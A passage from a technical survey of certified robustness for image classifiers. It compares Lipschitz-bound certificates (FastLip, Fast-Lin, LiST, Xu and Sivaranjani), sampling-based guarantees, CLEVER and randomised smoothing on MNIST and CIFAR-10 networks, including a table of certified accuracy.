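On small networks, the certified radii were within a factor of two to three of the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example, and the methods ran more than 10,000 times faster than the exact solver. On networks with up to seven layers and more than 10,000 units, they took tens of seconds per image.

Xu and Sivaranjani computed certified radii for an MNIST network with three hidden layers, which they had trained to keep its Jacobian small. They bounded the local ℓ2 constant on balls with radii from 1/256 to 1/2 around 20 sampled points. The product of the layers' constants was 236, and the average certified radius was 6.14 times the one computed from that product. Using the product, an image with a margin of 10 would have a certified radius of only 0.03, about the size of an eight-level change in one pixel's brightness.

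The bound comes from a numerical solver, which can stop at a wrong answer. Xu and Sivaranjani therefore check whether the solver's result satisfies the required matrix condition, and switch to a simpler method or a closed-form solution if it doesn't. Any weights that meet the condition give a valid bound, even if they aren't the best possible.

*LiST* certifies much larger networks. Its enforced limit L is global, so there is no ball to cap the radius. The paper counts an image as certified if the network classifies it correctly and its radius is at least 36/255, or about 0.141 in ℓ2. The table shows the results for CIFAR-10 networks trained with a fixed limit:

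| Enforced limit L | Margin needed for a radius of 0.141 | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 55.89 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 62.12 |
| 16 | 3.2 | 47.20 |
| 32 | 6.4 | 30.83 |
| 128 | 25.6 | 0.77 |

At any given radius, the true robust accuracy lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under attack. The paper's own training method, with a setting that pushes the network towards larger margins, reached a certified accuracy of 63.06 per cent at a radius of 0.141. The same network's accuracy on unmodified images was 76.93 per cent, so its true robust accuracy at that radius lies between these two figures.

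The gap between certified robustness and accuracy under attack can be very wide. With a limit of 128, the certificate covers less than 1 per cent of the images at a radius of 0.141, yet the network classified 32.76 per cent correctly under AutoAttack at the much larger radius of 0.5. Because AutoAttack is a strong attack, it is much more likely that the certificate is extremely loose than that the attack missed many adversarial examples.

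*LiST* gives no certified accuracy for its unconstrained networks, because they have no built-in bound. One of them, adversarially trained, had 61.88 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack at a radius of 0.5, compared with 53.04 per cent for the paper's best certified network. A user may therefore have to choose between higher accuracy under known attacks and a proof of robustness.

All of these certificates assume that the evaluator knows the exact weights and has implemented the method correctly. FastLip and Fast-Lin also assume ReLU units, Xu and Sivaranjani assume a feedforward network whose activations have known slope limits, and *LiST* assumes that every layer stays within its limit. The proofs assume exact arithmetic, so Goodfellow's point about rounding applies to them too, unless the software accounts for rounding error. The certificates also cover only perturbations in the stated norm,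 and a small rotation of the image can easily move it outside the certified ball.

### Probabilistic guarantees

Random sampling can support a weaker guarantee. If 512,000 independent random points in a ball all have the same predicted label, we can say with 95 per cent confidence that at most about six millionths of the ball's volume has a different label. This assumes nothing about the network, and masked gradients don't affect the test because it uses only predictions. But an attacker doesn't choose points at random, and even a wide region with a different label can fill far less than six millionths of a ball in 3,072 dimensions, so the guarantee can hold for an image that is easy to attack.

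CLEVER's extreme-value fit has no such confidence level. The theory describes the limit of very large samples, and the estimate relies on the steepest points following the same pattern as the sampled ones. Even a confidence interval for the fitted curve would depend on that assumption.

Randomised smoothing gives a probabilistic guarantee that does cover the worst perturbation. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* cites several papers that prove robustness from a randomised form of local smoothness. The usual method adds Gaussian noise to an image many times and returns the class that the network predicts most often. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning class has probability p, above one half, then no perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

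$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the winner. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the radius is about 0.58.

The network's Lipschitz constant doesn't appear in this formula, because averaging over the noise makes the vote smooth even if the network isn't. The evaluator has to estimate p from samples, so uses a lower confidence limit instead. The probability of error comes only from sampling, and more samples can reduce it. The guarantee applies to the vote, so it doesn't hold if someone deploys the network without the noise.
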